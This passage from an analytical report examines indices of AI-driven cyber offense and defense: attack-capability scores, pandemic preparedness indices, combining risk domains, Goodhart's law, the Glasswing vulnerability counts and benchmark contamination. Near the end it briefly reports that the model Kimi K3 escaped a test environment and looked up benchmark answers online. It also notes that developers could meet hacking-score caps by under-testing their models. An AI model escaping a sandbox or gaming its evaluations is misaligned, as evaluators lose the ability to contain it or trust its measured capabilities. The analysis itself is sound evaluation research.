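Using the lowest score as the index makes sense when attackers can choose the easiest way in, and averaging over DeepMind's basket of attacks was criticized for ignoring that choice. But the lowest score doesn't reflect improvements elsewhere, and the choice of normalization alone determines which score is lowest.

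### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026) introduced a composite index of AI attack capability. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and others, and the report urges organizations to adopt AI-enabled defenses, so the company has a commercial interest in how alarming the results look. However, the report includes both component scores for all 18 models tested, so readers can try other weights.

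The Cyber Weapon Index is the unweighted average of two scores. The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software, using one small program with a planted flaw and one large library with a real, previously unseen flaw. The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a test network, with and without stolen credentials. Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs, not from the models' claims.

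| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Objective | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Objective | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Objective | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Objective | 37 |

Muse Spark and GLM-5.2 both reached the attacker's final objective and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above them because it was better at finding flaws. That ranking may be reasonable for a measure of general capability, but someone worried about complete, unaided intrusions would want a different order.

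The top three places stay the same for any weight on vulnerability research above about 14%. Lower places are more sensitive to the weight. Kimi K3 is eighth if vulnerability research gets a quarter of the weight and fourth if it gets three-quarters. A geometric mean would tie eight models at zero because they scored zero on vulnerability research, even though one of them had obtained credentials inside the network and another had failed to get in at all.

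Readers can't test the weights inside each component. Booz Allen doesn't disclose how many points each stage is worth, how it divides points between the planted and the real flaw, or how many times it ran each test. These choices could matter more than the even split between the two scores. Muse Spark's kill-chain score is only three points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a larger bonus for reaching the objective would widen that gap.

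The index also tests the model without the software around it. Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos when connected to an attack harness, which supplies tools and memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13 on the index without one. Because the index covers only attack, a rise in its scores can't show whether attackers are gaining on defenders.

### How a preparedness index fared in a pandemic

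COVID-19 tested the Global Health Security Index on a larger scale than any cyber index has been tested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preparedness for outbreaks, using 140 questions grouped into 34 indicators and six categories. The United States came first with 83.5.

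Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of +0.31 between the 2019 scores and reported deaths per million up to July 2020, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. Once they accounted for other factors, the score was not a significant predictor of deaths, but the share of people aged 65 and over was, with each extra percentage point associated with about 10% more deaths.

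But reported deaths depend on how completely a country records them. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If a well-prepared country loses 1,000 people per million and records 75% of them, while a badly prepared one loses 2,000 and records 9%, the official figures are 750 and 180 per million. After correcting for under-counting and age, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower in the first 100 days.

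An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards. This supports the index, but the result did not hold with the World Health Organization's or *The Economist*'s excess-death estimates. Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Both Ledesma studies mainly used the index's 2021 edition, with the 2019 scores only as a check, so they are weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the outcome.

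The index's correlation with deaths per person also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that, in major EU countries and the UK, the correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

A negative correlation might only mean that the index measures wealth and good government. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that higher 2021 scores went with lower excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weaker and mostly not statistically significant within the groups of advanced and emerging economies. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that government effectiveness, one small part of the index, had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess deaths, compared with −0.39 for the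 whole index. The other parts seem to have made the index a worse predictor of deaths than government effectiveness alone.

These results also show a problem with outcome-based weights. When Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one regression for 2021, only early detection and the general risk environment were significantly associated with mortality. Weights based on that regression would give the other four categories little or no weight because of data from one disease in one year. A cyber index would face the same counting problem as the early COVID-19 studies. Firms with good security notice more of their break-ins, so a sound index could look worthless when tested against reported incidents.

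### How often the verdict changes

The handbook recommends varying the uncertain choices and reporting how the results change. Welsch similarly suggests that, when no index is meaningful, analysts compute many versions and report how many show an improvement.

For the invented scorecard, we can do this exactly. Suppose every set of four weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely. Defense gained on one line, by an amount $a$ after normalization, and lost on the other three, by $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. The share of weightings in which defense comes out ahead is

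$$\frac{a}{a+b_1}\times\frac{a}{a+b_2}\times\frac{a}{a+b_3}$$

For the geometric mean, $a$ and the $b$'s are changes in logarithms. The ratios below use the first year as the base.

| Method (invented data) | Verdict with equal weights | Weightings that favor defense |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, ranges as above | Offense | 3% |
| Z-scores | Defense | 55% |
| Ratios, arithmetic mean, protected accounts | Offense | 1% |
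| Ratios, arithmetic mean, exposed accounts | Defense | 74% |
| Ratios, geometric mean, protected accounts | Offense | 0.3% |
| Ratios, geometric mean, exposed accounts | Offense | 36% |

If the six methods count equally, defense gains in 28% of combinations. Adding another method that uses exposed accounts would raise this figure, so it isn't the probability that defense really gained, although Welsch calls such a figure a sort of likelihood. It is more useful for finding out which choices matter.

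Here the choice of method affects the verdict more than the weights do. If every weight has to be between 15% and 35%, changing the weights doesn't change the verdict under four of the six methods. Three of those four favor offense and one favors defense. An analyst would do better to settle whether protected or exposed accounts are the right measure than to spend weeks asking experts for weights.

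The choice of indicators needs testing too. Time to exploit has the most doubtful data of the four indicators and shows the largest loss for defense under most of these methods. Dropping it raises the share of combinations that favor defense from 28% to 43%. With equal weights, three of the six methods then favor defense and three favor offense.

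## Combining domains into one verdict

The invented scorecard covers only cybersecurity. Someone choosing which defensive technologies to fund may also care about biological threats, false information and physical attacks, and may want to know whether defenders are gaining overall. But a single verdict is hard to reach even within cybersecurity.

### Many balances within cybersecurity

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about what makes such conflict distinctive. Lohn then considered how each might change as AI improves, and listed 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict, but did not give a single answer about which side it will help.

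Many of the effects could favor either attackers or defenders. Replacing employees who fall for deceptive emails with AI agents removes one weakness, but attackers can manipulate AI agents too. If a few AI systems write most of the world's software, the same flaw could appear in thousands of products, though developers could tell those systems to vary their work. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, says there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

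Lohn also points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the risk of conflict, spending, damage, influence or even inconvenience. People who have to remember thirty passwords are inconvenienced by a balance that favors offense, even if nobody ever breaks into their accounts. Measuring everything in money wouldn't help much, since estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million in an earlier RAND report that Lohn co-wrote. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable".

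The verdict may also depend on the time period. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term but says it could favor defenders later, given sustained investment and coordination.

### What is known in each domain

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so there is plenty of data on them. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of about $500 billion for worldwide annual damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better surveys could narrow that range.

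Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost no data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Later incidents can reveal errors in a cyber estimate, but they may never do so for a biological one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, but there have been too few attacks to check this.

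A biological scorecard therefore has to rely on capability tests and preparedness targets, such as how quickly a country could produce a vaccine. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the best AI models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. Trials that measure how much a model helps people have less clear results. In Anthropic's trials, participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so these differences may be noise. Even a reliable result would not show how often people would attempt attacks.

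Analysts can easily find attempts to spread false information, but they have trouble identifying which ones succeeded. A false post may get a million views without changing any minds, while one that fools only ten election officials could do serious damage. In the physical domain, analysts can count many countries' missiles and aircraft, but wars between major powers are too rare to show how those weapons would perform. An attack cost or success rate may therefore be observed in one domain and estimated with a model in another.

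### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Even with perfect data, the right way to combine domains would depend on how harm arises. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which are things like flood protection that a whole community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the total amount of protection is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added two other cases, in which it equals the smallest contribution or the largest. If the contributions are $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the three rules are

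$$X_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i x_i,\qquad X_{\text{weakest}}=\min_i x_i,\qquad X_{\text{best}}=\max_i x_i$$

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city under attack. The city's safety might depend on the total work people put into one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls.

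Fraud losses follow the sum rule. Preventing a $500 theft from one household lowers the national total by $500, whatever happens to other households.

A company guarding a secret design has a weakest-link problem. Suppose a thief could get the design by hacking for $2 million, by bribing an employee for $500,000, or by burglary for $300,000. The design is only as safe as its protection against burglary, and doubling the cost of hacking would not protect it from a thief who knows all three costs.

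Vaccine development is closer to the best-shot case. If ten laboratories work on a vaccine and one succeeds, everyone can use it, and the nine failures matter much less.

The rule for combining contributions determines which improvements count. If three contributions are 2, 5 and 9, raising the 2 to 3 improves the result under the sum and weakest-link rules but not under the best-shot rule. Raising the 9 to 10 improves it under the sum and best-shot rules but not under the weakest-link rule. Varian finds that, when participants' costs differ, adding more participants tends to make a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

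An equally weighted average across domains assumes the sum rule, since an average is a sum divided by the number of items. The sum rule is reasonable for combining the damage from cybercrime and burglary. The weakest-link rule makes sense across domains only when different attacks lead to the same goal, as with the secret design. Taking the lower of a country's cyber and biosecurity scores would not make sense, because a criminal who wants money from a bank can't get it by starting an epidemic.

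### The chance of at least one catastrophe

For catastrophic risks, we may care most about getting through the year without any catastrophe. If the yearly chances in different domains are $p_1,\ldots,p_n$ and the catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose three domains have yearly chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%.

| Change (invented data) | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average improvement across domains |
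|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | – |
| Halve the 1% risk | 1.10% | 17% |
| Halve the 0.5% risk | 1.35% | 17% |
| Halve the 0.1% risk | 1.54% | 17% |

An index that averages the percentage improvements would give all three changes the same score, because each cuts one of the three risks by 50%. But halving the largest risk reduces the overall risk about ten times as much as halving the smallest, so cutting the largest by 5% would do about as much good as halving the smallest.

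The calculation requires probabilities that nobody can estimate well. A domain with a 1% yearly risk has a 74% chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe, and a domain with a 0.1% risk has a 97% chance, so 30 years without one is only weak evidence that a risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. If the smallest risk in the example were really 1%, halving it would be as valuable as halving the largest.

Independence is another doubtful assumption. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) objects to using the same formula to combine losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether data stay secret, unaltered and accessible), because an attacker can choose to damage several together. Similarly, a war could bring cyber, biological and physical attacks in the same year. If the two smaller catastrophes in the example happened only in years when the largest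 one did, the overall chance would be 1%, and halving the smallest risk wouldn't reduce it.

The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose the 1% catastrophe would kill one million people and the 0.1% catastrophe would kill 100 million. Their expected death tolls are 10,000 and 100,000 a year, so halving the smaller probability would save ten times as many lives as halving the larger one.

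### Where to set the threshold

The domains need a shared definition of catastrophe before these probabilities can be combined. California's AI safety law, SB-53, uses more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

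A threshold with two units also implies an exchange rate between them. If 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, one death equals $20 million. If one million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, one death equals $100,000. The first definition therefore gives a death 200 times as much weight relative to money as the second. Probably no one intended this, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. For harms such as the loss of democratic norms, they use verbal descriptions instead of numbers.

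Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Assuming no additional AI-specific precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". With enough overlap, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

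Expected harm avoids the need for a threshold, but it can hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to an AI model with strong hacking skills could add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing. The total is far above SB-53's $1 billion legal threshold, but the paper notes that this doesn't mean any single incident would reach it.

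Like SaferAI's models, the estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. For biology, the paper proposes counting casualties instead of dollars and doesn't estimate a total. Both domains can therefore use the same formula for expected harm, but their results can't yet be added together.

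### Keeping the domains separate

One alternative is not to combine the domains at all. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon and colleagues, 2015), a RAND study, assesses ten areas of military operations, including attacks on air bases, attacks on ships, and cyberwarfare. It considers hypothetical conflicts over Taiwan and over the Spratly Islands, which are much farther from the Chinese coast, in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017 (the 2017 results were projections). It rates nine of the areas on a five-color scale from a major American advantage to a major Chinese one.

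The tenth area, nuclear stability, had its own scale, which measured how confident each country could be that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. Both countries can be confident at the same time, which the researchers regard as stabilizing, so a gain for one side isn't necessarily a loss for the other. The five-color scale would have concealed this.

Heginbotham and colleagues gave no total score and built no model linking the areas. Adding up the colors would have been misleading, because the two sides had different tasks. To win either conflict, China would need an advantage in nearly every area at once, while the United States could achieve its defensive goals with an advantage in only a few. If each side led in the same number of areas, that would therefore not mean the contest was even. The researchers still concluded that the overall trend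 favored China, but they based that judgment on a discussion of how the areas interact, which readers can dispute without having to analyze a formula.

*Dominance* is a stricter approach. It needs no weights because it gives a verdict only when at least one line favors one side and none favors the other. The Diplomat's *China-US War Over Taiwan and Spratlys* (2015) reports RAND's results by area. In the Spratly scenario for 2017, no area favored China, so the verdict under dominance is for the United States. In the Taiwan scenario, some areas favored each side, so dominance gives no verdict.

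Dominance often gives no verdict, especially when a scorecard is long. If each indicator has an independent 90% chance of favoring defense, four indicators will all do so 66% of the time, but ten will all do so only 35% of the time. Adding an indicator can remove a verdict but can't reverse one, so anyone who dislikes a result can block it by finding one more indicator that points the other way, however trivial. The mixed trends that Healey and Jain found in cybersecurity would prevent a verdict even without a biological indicator.

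### Dividing a budget

The case for one number is that governments have to divide money among domains. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, examined whether the department could analyze terrorism and natural disasters together. According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the council found that combining such different risks in a common metric was impractical and likely to mislead. The department still had to set priorities, and in 2016 it asked RAND to help by identifying the greatest natural and man-made threats, according to Domestic Preparedness.

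Any division of money implies relative values for different harms. Suppose the last $1 million spent on cybersecurity prevents $5 million in losses, and the last $1 million spent on biosecurity prevents half a death on average. If officials think this division is exactly right, they are treating one death as equivalent to $10 million in losses. If they refuse to name that figure, nobody can question it. They should move money to biosecurity if they value a death at $20 million, as SB-53 implies, and to cybersecurity if they value it at $100,000.

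Officials don't always need precise estimates to make such choices. If they agree on the value of a life, they can prefer one program to another when its lowest plausible benefit is greater than the other's highest. This is dominance applied to ranges. It will often fail for biological risks because the ranges are so wide. Officials will then have to use their judgment, but they can at least state the probabilities and exchange rate behind their decision.

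Funders also need to know how much each program would reduce risk, which a verdict about who is winning doesn't measure. Suppose $10 million could cut the yearly risk of one catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%, or of another from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the catastrophes would be equally bad, the second program is five times as effective, even though it addresses a risk only a tenth as large. Defenders may be furthest behind in a domain where more money would achieve very little. Lohn similarly argues that the goal in cybersecurity is to find technologies and policies that shift the balance toward defense, whichever side has the advantage.

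## What happens when tracked indicators become targets

If a government pays for whatever raises an indicator, people will look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may do little for security. This is an instance of the economist Charles Goodhart's law, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. An indicator can track security well for years and stop doing so once budgets or reputations depend on it.

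### Four ways an indicator fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the indicator and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a ministry tests 20 intrusion detectors and buys the one with the highest score, but half of the variation in scores between products is noise. If the winner scored 20 points above average, it is probably only about 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score.

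In *extremal* Goodhart, people push the indicator outside the range where it tracked the goal. Cutting the median patching time from 43 days to 20 would probably prevent break-ins, but cutting it to an hour would leave no time for testing, and faulty patches might take down more systems than attackers do.

In causal Goodhart, the indicator and the goal are correlated, but changing the indicator doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Similarly, firms with multifactor authentication probably take other precautions too, so comparing firms with and without it would overstate how many break-ins a law forcing careless firms to switch it on would prevent.

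In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody works against the indicator on purpose. This may be someone the indicator is used to judge, such as a software vendor that wants a good score. Attackers also respond, even if they have never heard of the scorecard, by moving to whatever route is still easy.

Suppose criminals break into 1,000 accounts a year with stolen passwords and 500 by phoning help desks. A campaign cuts the password break-ins by 80%, to 200. If criminals make up half of the 800 lost break-ins through help desks, the total falls from 1,500 to 1,100. The scorecard's password line shows an 80% improvement, although total break-ins have fallen by 27%.

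Healey and Jain count displacement as progress when attackers shift to harder methods, and they cite Verizon data in which breaches that depend on tricking a person fell by roughly 25%. But an indicator that tracks a single route can't show whether attackers have given up or moved to another route.

Optimizing an indicator can also harm the goal it is meant to track. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

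### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the CVE catalog gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to early November, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. A scorecard could count this as a loss for defenders, because software has more known vulnerabilities, or as a gain, because defenders can now fix them.

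In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that shows how much the choice of what to count matters. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes the totals for this work on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Count | Total on November 2, 2026 | What it rewards |
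|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from AI | 37,966 | Running more scans |
| Candidates that outside firms confirmed | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Finding real flaws, even known ones |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Sending reports |
| Reported flaws with a released fix | 629 | Getting fixes, or picking easy flaws |

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity used a different figure for fixes, counting only 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's separate public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of numbers and found that the dashboard's 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

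Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives a fix rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws gives 12%. Unchecked candidates lower the first rate, even though many of them may not be flaws. The second rate excludes them, so Anthropic could raise it by sending fewer reports.

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault when the article came out. But on its dashboard, the company concedes part of the criticism by calling the number of patches a more reliable, though lagging, proxy for impact than the number of confirmed flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before details become public, some fixes appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded.

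The first reason has since weakened. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws in that first batch, only 39% of the batch had a known fix more than five months later. (The share would be higher if some of those reports have since turned out to be duplicates.)

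Rewarding discovery can slow down repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 of the reports he had received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Garrity thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. However, that percentage covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic has sent thousands of others to maintainers without that check, often at the maintainers' request. The rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

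The gap between finding and fixing is much smaller when the same organization does both. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, and credits the checking it does before reporting them. That supports a target based on fixes, but a finder could also reach 80% by choosing simple flaws in projects that respond quickly.

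A finder's report may not be what led to a fix. In June, VulnCheck noticed several ledger entries whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. In a similar case in the encryption library OpenSSL, another company had found the flaw and supplied the fix first.

Garrity also found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. The Zero Day Clock's figures imply a rate of about 1.5% for all published flaws, which would be about seven of the 442, although most of these flaws are only months old. Garrity treats the low number as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but it would also be low if maintainers had fixed dangerous flaws in time. A target of finding flaws that attackers later exploit would therefore reward failure to fix them.

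### A hacking score as a safety target

AI developers can also aim for a lower score. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

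The cut doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 in percentage points, or a little over a quarter in log-odds. It also may not stop an attacker who can try again. If failures were independent, an attacker with two attempts at 81% would succeed at least once 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt before the cut. The true figure is lower because some failures must come from tasks the model can't do at all.

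Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and the score is informative on that narrower question. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short of that score, which the uncut version would have beaten. An attacker who only wants the best downloadable model for such tasks therefore gains nothing by choosing Kimi K3.1 Pro over DeepSeek's model.

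But the cut probably prevents few attacks today, since an attacker can use DeepSeek's model instead. An attacker could also retrain the open weights on the missing material, which a test of the released model doesn't measure. To learn about misuse, we would need to know how many people attack with such models, how often they succeed and what they would have used otherwise.

If regulators set a maximum hacking score, developers could meet it in several ways. They could remove the model's hacking skill, which might also make it worse at finding flaws for defenders. They could teach the model to refuse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on most attempts in the July 2026 cost study before its testers were verified. Or they could test the model without trying to get its best performance. These methods would affect attackers very differently, even if they produced identical scores.

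### Recalling the answers

Some scores rise without anyone intending to cheat, because a test's questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data. This is called *contamination*. The defensive test in that cost study is especially vulnerable to contamination because its records of staged attacks have been public since 2017.

Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by giving six models the questions without access to the attack records, the web or any other tool. In one version, the models received only the question. In another, they also received the official answers to earlier questions in the investigation, which the full test supplies for 23 of its 31 questions.

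| Model | Full test | No tools, earlier answers given | No tools, question only | Share of remaining points won by investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 50% |

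Three of the models earned at least half of the points without looking at any evidence, and the last column roughly corrects for this. With earlier answers supplied, Opus 4.8 could get 74.8% of the points without tools, leaving 25.2%. Its full score was 19.1 points higher, which is 76% of the remainder. By this measure, the leader drops to fourth place and Terra comes first.

The correction assumes that tools never make a model lose a point it could have won without them. It is also unfair to models that recall a lot, because the questions left over may be the hardest. A model can legitimately work out the next answer from earlier ones. Each control was also run only once. Kassianik and colleagues consider the results consistent with contamination but do not establish how it happened.

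Contamination can bias a whole scorecard toward offense or defense. If the defensive test is old and public while the offensive test is new, memorization will make defense look stronger than it is. Defense could even appear to improve each year as more write-ups of the old test enter the training data.

### Turning indicators into goals

Healey and Jain want their project to move eventually from indicators to "desired future states", such as cutting the worldwide average time to detect an intruder from days to under 24 hours. Aspen Digital proposes reducing the share of software with critical flaws from around 50% to 25% in five years and 5% in ten. It also wants the average age of flaws that attackers successfully exploit to be under one year.

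A country could meet all three goals without improving its security. For the detection goal, suppose it has 90 ransomware attacks, which reveal themselves after 12 hours, and ten spying operations, which defenders find after 30 days. The average detection time is about three and a half days. If defenders stop finding the spying operations, the average falls to 12 hours and the country meets the goal. It also meets the goal if ransomware attacks rise from 90 to 590 and nothing else changes.

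The share of software with critical flaws depends on what counts as one piece of software. A company with one large application that contains a single critical flaw has a flaw rate of 100%. If it splits the application into 20 smaller ones without fixing the flaw, the rate falls to 5%. It could also lower the rate by disputing which flaws count as critical.

Suppose the target is a lower average age for exploited flaws, and attackers use 20 flaws that are four years old on average. If AI then gives them 80 more that are a month old, the average age falls to about ten months. The target is met because attackers have five times as many flaws to use, even though defenders haven't closed any of the old ones.

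Still, the case for targets is strong. Aspen Digital blames much of the growing backlog of unfixed flaws on software companies assigning engineers to new features instead of security work. A public goal gives managers a reason to assign more of them to security. Healey and Jain hope to see incidents fall while the use of technology keeps growing. They compare this to carbon emissions, which rose with economic output until some countries invested heavily in breaking the link.

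The goal for critical flaws may also be too modest to invite much gaming. Aspen Digital reports that the share of applications without a major flaw is rising by about four percentage points a year. Cutting the share with such a flaw from 50% to 25% in five years requires five points a year, and getting from there to 5% requires four. An industry that can nearly reach a target by carrying on as before has little reason to distort its data, but reaching the target wouldn't show that setting it had helped.

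### Why a ranking is more tempting

The World Bank's Doing Business index combined many measures of regulation into one ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company. The bank ended it in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. In the 2018 edition, altered data had put China 78th instead of 85th.

A composite index gives governments more ways to raise their score than any single component does. If an index averages ten components, each scored from 0 to 100, a government can gain one point overall by gaining ten on any one of them. It will probably choose to shorten a form rather than overhaul its courts. If several countries are within a point of each other, the extra point could move it up several places, and the ranking won't show which component changed.

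Governments also tend to be rewarded for the overall result. A minister can announce a rise of seven places in a famous ranking, while few voters would care how many days it takes to register a warehouse. Each component counts for only a tenth of the total, so a small falsehood has little effect on a country's score, but it can still change the country's rank when scores are close.

An offense-defense index would have the same problem. In the min-max version of the invented scorecard, five more points of login coverage offset $1 billion of extra losses. An official could gain those points by deleting dormant accounts that had no protection. Nobody would be much safer, but the index would count the change as equal to preventing $1 billion of theft.

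### Remedies

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is inherent in metrics. The available remedies make metrics harder to game or make gaming easier to notice, and the evidence for them is uneven.

*Held-out tests* keep the questions secret until the model takes the test. There is good evidence that models memorize test answers, both from the no-tools results and from the 29-point drop in hacking success rates when researchers removed memorized cases. Kassianik and colleagues recommend private tests, reworded questions and questions about fresh incidents. But a secret test is hard for outsiders to check, and it becomes less secret with use if developers can see the questions sent to their models. It also has to be isolated from the internet. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers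 online.

*Paired indicators* put a measure that is easy to game beside one that would get worse if people gamed the first. For example, Garrity could criticize Glasswing's count of flaws found only because Anthropic also published the number fixed. Pairing is also useful in Aspen Digital's data, where firms were fixing flaws slightly faster while their backlogs grew.

A scorecard could also pair patching speed with the share of flaws reopened because the first fix failed. If a company halves its patching time but has to redo 30% of its patches instead of 5%, the second measure would show that its faster patches fail more often. This could soon matter more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, which would give maintainers less time to test their fixes.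 The argument for this pairing is sensible but rests more on reasoning than on trials.

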